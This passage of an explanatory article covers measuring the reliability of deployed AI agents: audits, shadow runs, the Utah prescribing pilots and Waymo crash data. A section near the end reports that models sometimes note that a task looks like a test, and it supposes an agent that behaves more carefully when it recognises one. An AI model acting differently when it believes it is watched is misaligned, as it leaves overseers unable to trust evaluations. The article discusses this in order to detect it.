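| Random audit | Failures in finished cases, including unreported ones | Very rare failures and the auditor's own errors | Customers, until an audit finds the problem |

The clerk's decision is a convenient answer key for a shadow run, but clerks make mistakes too. If clerks are wrong on 3% of enquiries, the agent on 2.1%, and their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be wrong on about 5% of enquiries. A company that counted every disagreement as an agent failure would record more than twice the agent's actual failure rate. Someone should review the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the agent. They should also review a random sample of the agreements, because the agent and the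 clerk can make the same mistake.

Supervised use produces two failure rates, and neither is the rate at which the agent would fail alone. If that rate is 2.1% and clerks catch 80% of the agent's mistakes, they will correct 1.7% of its proposals, and 0.4% of customers will still receive a wrong result. A second reviewer can estimate how many mistakes the clerks missed by checking a random sample of the proposals they approved.

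When the company releases the agent to a share of traffic, it should assign whole enquiries at random, so that a customer's follow-up messages stay with the agent. Limiting the release to volunteers or quiet hours would bring back the selection effects of a badly run pilot. Random assignment also lets the company test whether the agent does better than the clerks it would replace, but to detect a difference between rates of 2.1% and 3% with 80% power, the company needs to judge about 4,800 enquiries in each group.

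Errors now reach customers, and at the costs assumed earlier for each type of failure, they would cost about $4,300 per thousand enquiries, almost nine tenths of it from closures. The company could avoid most of that cost while it learns by releasing the agent on routine questions and disputes and having clerks still approve closures.

### Utah's AI-issued prescriptions

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 follows a similar sequence. Nolla Health's system uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose topical treatments from a preapproved set for adults with non-severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then issues prescriptions on its own while a physician reviews its decisions daily and, later, a sample of them each week.

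If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. If they find none in 500, the bound falls to about 0.6%. The second figure assumes that the daily reviews end with the 500th patient, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600 and the bound to 0.5%.

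These bounds hold only if the patients are independent and similar to later patients, which may not be true of the first people to sign up for an app. The system may also fail repeatedly on one kind of patient, such as people with a condition that looks like acne in photographs. If such a group makes up 5% of patients, the first 500 will include about 25 of them. Even if the system decides all 25 cases correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is 11%.

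The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same and that physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound after 500 patients doubles to 1.2%. A physician who reviews the same photographs and answers as the system may miss anything they leave out, and an allergic reaction may not appear until weeks later.

Weekly sampling is a slow way to find an uncommon error. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the system is wrong on one in 200. The physician has a less than 10% chance of seeing an error in any given week, and would need 30 weeks to have a 95% chance. By then, many patients could have received a wrong prescription.

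The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability, including in its terms of service, for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. This liability applies only after patients have been harmed. The agreement also provides for state-vetted outside auditors to validate the company's statistics.

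No results from the pilot appear to be public yet, but when they are, they can be compared with Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate of disagreement is 4%, about four of the first 100 patients should have a disagreement, and the chance of nine or more is only about 2%. The reviewers will have to decide which disagreements are errors, because if they count them all, a record with no errors would also be surprising.

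Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how hard such comparisons can be. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites company data from before the launch, in which the AI's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

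The drop from 99% to 91% doesn't prove that the AI did worse in service, because the two figures measure different things. The 99% was how often the AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' in urgent-care cases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Its diagnoses in those cases matched the doctors' only four times in five. The 91% was agreement on renewals, which nobody had measured earlier, so the 99% was a poor predictor of it.

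Doctronic's live figure also depends on what counts as agreement. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first did not approve, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. At least one physician approved in 97% of cases. Physicians also thought that 31% of the AI's clinical escalations were overly cautious. If that share applies to all the requests the AI declined to renew, the first physician agreed with the AI on about 85% of requests overall.

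The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Comparing these rates is sensible when the right decision is a matter of judgement, but it can't reveal mistakes that physicians and the AI share. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

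Doctronic's release plan treats different kinds of request separately. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew drugs in that class without them, and about 10% at random afterwards. If they find no errors in those 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2% at 95% confidence. A single count across all 191 drugs could have consisted mostly of common, easy renewals, with too few of the rarer, harder ones to test them properly.

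### Separating a changed mix from a changed failure rate

Suppose the billing company has now released its agent and audited 1,000 demands chosen at random. The agent failed on 36, or 3.6%, although the test had predicted 2.1%.

| Type of demand | Share: expected | Share: live | Failure rate: predicted | Failure rate: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 70% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Dispute | 25% | 30% | 4% | 6% |
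| Account closure | 5% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| All demands | 100% | 100% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

If p and θ are the predicted share and failure rate of each type, and p′ and θ′ are the live ones, the gap splits into two sums:

θ′ − θ (overall) = Σ(p′ₖ − pₖ)θₖ + Σp′ₖ(θ′ₖ − θₖ)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix at the old failure rates, which is 0.9 percentage points, mostly from the extra closures. The second is the effect of the new failure rates, which adds 0.6 points, all from disputes. The company could therefore correct more than half of the prediction error by updating the mix, without any new data on the agent's failure rates.

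The evidence for the two parts differs in strength. Chance can't plausibly explain 100 closures when the company expected 50. But the dispute figure comes from 18 failures in 300 audited disputes, and if the agent still failed on 4% of disputes, 18 or more failures would occur about 6% of the time. The predicted 4% also has sampling error. The company should audit more disputes before blaming the agent. With 1,000 audited, a 6% failure rate would be clearly distinguishable from 4%.

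If the rise is real, the company can rerun the original test disputes on the live version. A failure rate well above 4% would suggest that the agent or its tools has changed. If the rate is still 4%, customers are probably sending harder disputes than before, or the test disputes were easier than real ones from the start.

### Complaints and ratings

Collecting complaints costs much less than running audits, but complaints give a biased count of failures. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests and fails on 210. Customers notice 60% of the failures and complain about a quarter of those they notice, which produces about 32 complaints. If they also complain about 1% of the 9,790 correct answers because they dislike them, that adds 98 more. Three quarters of the complaints would then be about correct answers, and 178 failures would go unreported.

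Counting complaints can also reward the wrong behaviour. Customers seldom complain about a refund they should not have received, so an agent that granted every refund request would probably get fewer complaints than one that followed the policy.

Ratings depend on which customers give them. If 20% of the customers who notice a failure give a rating, compared with 5% of everyone else, about 4.9% of ratings will be bad. That is more than twice the real failure rate, even though 40% of the failures went unnoticed. If annoyed customers leave without giving a rating, the ratings will understate the failure rate instead.

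Official reports need the same caution. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. The lack of reports is reassuring about harm that patients would recognise and report, but physicians were still authorising every renewal at the time. Pan and colleagues use accounts of AI incidents to classify causes but do not calculate incident rates, because nobody recorded how much work the systems had done.

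Complaints are still useful for finding kinds of failure the auditors hadn't thought of. A sudden rise in complaints is also a reason to look more closely, unless the company has just made it easier to complain.

### When usage changes

A method for recalculating reliability after usage changes is more than thirty years old. Wohlin (1995), in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, proposed six steps for systems such as telephone exchanges, where retesting everything for each new service would be very expensive:

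1. Set the required reliability.
2. Before testing, estimate how many faults each part of the software contains.
3. During testing, record where the faults are, so that the number left in each part can be estimated.
4. Measure how long each service takes to run.
5. Estimate how likely each remaining fault is to cause a failure when someone uses that part.
6. Simulate use under the new profile and record the running time between failures.

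In Wohlin's invented example, the software has to run for 50 units of time between failures. Its four services contain an estimated 15 faults, and testing finds seven, leaving an estimated eight. The software meets the requirement under the original usage profile. In a simulation of the new profile, seven failures occur after gaps of 1 to 75.75 units, averaging about 24, and only one gap exceeds 50. The developers should therefore do more testing before usage changes.

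The weak point is the estimate of hidden faults, and Wohlin accepted that only experience would show whether the procedure predicts what users will see. An agent's faults can't be listed and counted, so the billing company would do better to recalculate the weighted sum of failure rates using the new shares.

Wohlin also expected a wrong profile to make software look too reliable, because testers find and remove faults where they expect heavy use, and real users then go to the less tested parts. If an agent stays unchanged during the test, a wrong profile can make it look either more or less reliable than it is. But testing one kind of demand only a few times still leaves its failure rate uncertain. Suppose the agent failed on three of 21 closures in the test. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on closures runs from 3% to 36%. Closures then contribute between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage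 points to the overall failure rate if they are 5% of demands, and between 0.8 and 9.1 points if they grow to 25%. The company would have to test more closures to get a useful estimate for the new mix.

### When to test again

Zhao recommends tying each reliability claim to a version of the service and stating which changes would require a new assessment. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that evidence goes out of date when the model, its data or its tools change. The billing company could list these changes before release.

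| What changes | How the company finds out | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model or instructions | Notice from the vendor, and a fixed set of requests that it reruns every day | Everything, on fresh requests |
| Tools | Changed fields, new error messages, slower replies | Requests that use the tool, plus a sample of the rest |
| Data | A new refund policy or price list, or a merger of customer records | Requests whose correct answers depend on the data |
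| Users | Weekly shares of each type, language and channel | New or thinly tested types; otherwise the company recalculates |

Small adjustments count as changes. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many refusals overcautious. The extra approvals would be borderline cases that the old version had sent to a physician, so the 91% agreement rate would not cover them. The state also removed one drug from the Doctronic list. If the system handles the other drugs as before, that change only requires recalculating the rate without the removed drug.

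Some changes arrive without notice, so the company also needs an alarm based on results. With 200 audits a week and a predicted failure rate of 2.1%, it expects about four failures a week. If it investigates whenever there are ten or more, it will have a false alarm about once in 90 weeks. If the failure rate doubles, the alarm will go off in about a third of weeks, so the company will typically take around three weeks to notice. A lower threshold would find problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

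### Agents that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Suppose the billing agent recognises half its test requests and takes more care with them, failing on 1% of those and 3.2% of the others. The measured failure rate would be 2.1%, but the rate with real customers would be 3.2%. The test could instead overstate the failure rate if the agent takes more risks when it thinks no real customer is involved.

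Test accounts often contain clues that they are fake, such as round balances, invented names and no history older than a week. Building the test from real work removes many of these clues. OpenAI has done this with past ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details and having a new model write the next reply. K-Bench likewise used scientists' first messages word for word. This is harder for an agent that takes actions, because its tools also have to respond realistically. In a shadow run, where the agent's actions are not carried out, it may issue a refund, check the balance and find it unchanged.

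The company can measure how much the test set-up affects the results by running the same 1,000 real requests through the live system in shadow mode and through the test system, then comparing the failure rates. If the rates differ, the agent may have recognised the test, or there may be a simpler cause, such as a missing permission. Removing the clues that identify the test, one at a time, can help to show which. Searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests is a weaker check, because the agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

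### What Waymo's mileage can establish

Waymo's driverless taxis have produced one of the largest field records of any AI system. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that, over 271 million miles, its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. If the crashes are independent and the human figure is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 84%. No laboratory test could measure safety on real roads this precisely. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, but that estimate is less precise because serious crashes are rarer.

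The sampling error is now small enough that the choice of human benchmark may matter more. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, and a national average would include roads where Waymo doesn't operate. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are easy to get for human drivers but much harder to sort through for driverless cars.

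TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. The result supports Waymo's main claim, but the 68% figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's own percentage because the mileage and methods differ.

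The average also doesn't show the large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. If Waymo moved much of its driving from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall advantage would shrink even if the cars drove as before.

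An average injury rate can also hide serious failures. If a driverless car entered a closed construction zone without hitting anyone, the injury rate would not change. Even a very large record may contain few examples of a rare situation. If cars came across a freeway closure once every ten million miles, they would encounter only about 27 in 271 million miles. Even if they handled all 27 correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate at closures would still be more than 10%. Because the cars run similar software, several can also make the same mistake in one place, and a calculation that treats miles as independent does not account for this.

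The billing company should decide in advance which single events will make it restrict the agent, regardless of the average failure rate. One wrongly closed account would hardly change the weekly rate, but it could be reason enough to send all closures back to clerks until engineers find the cause.
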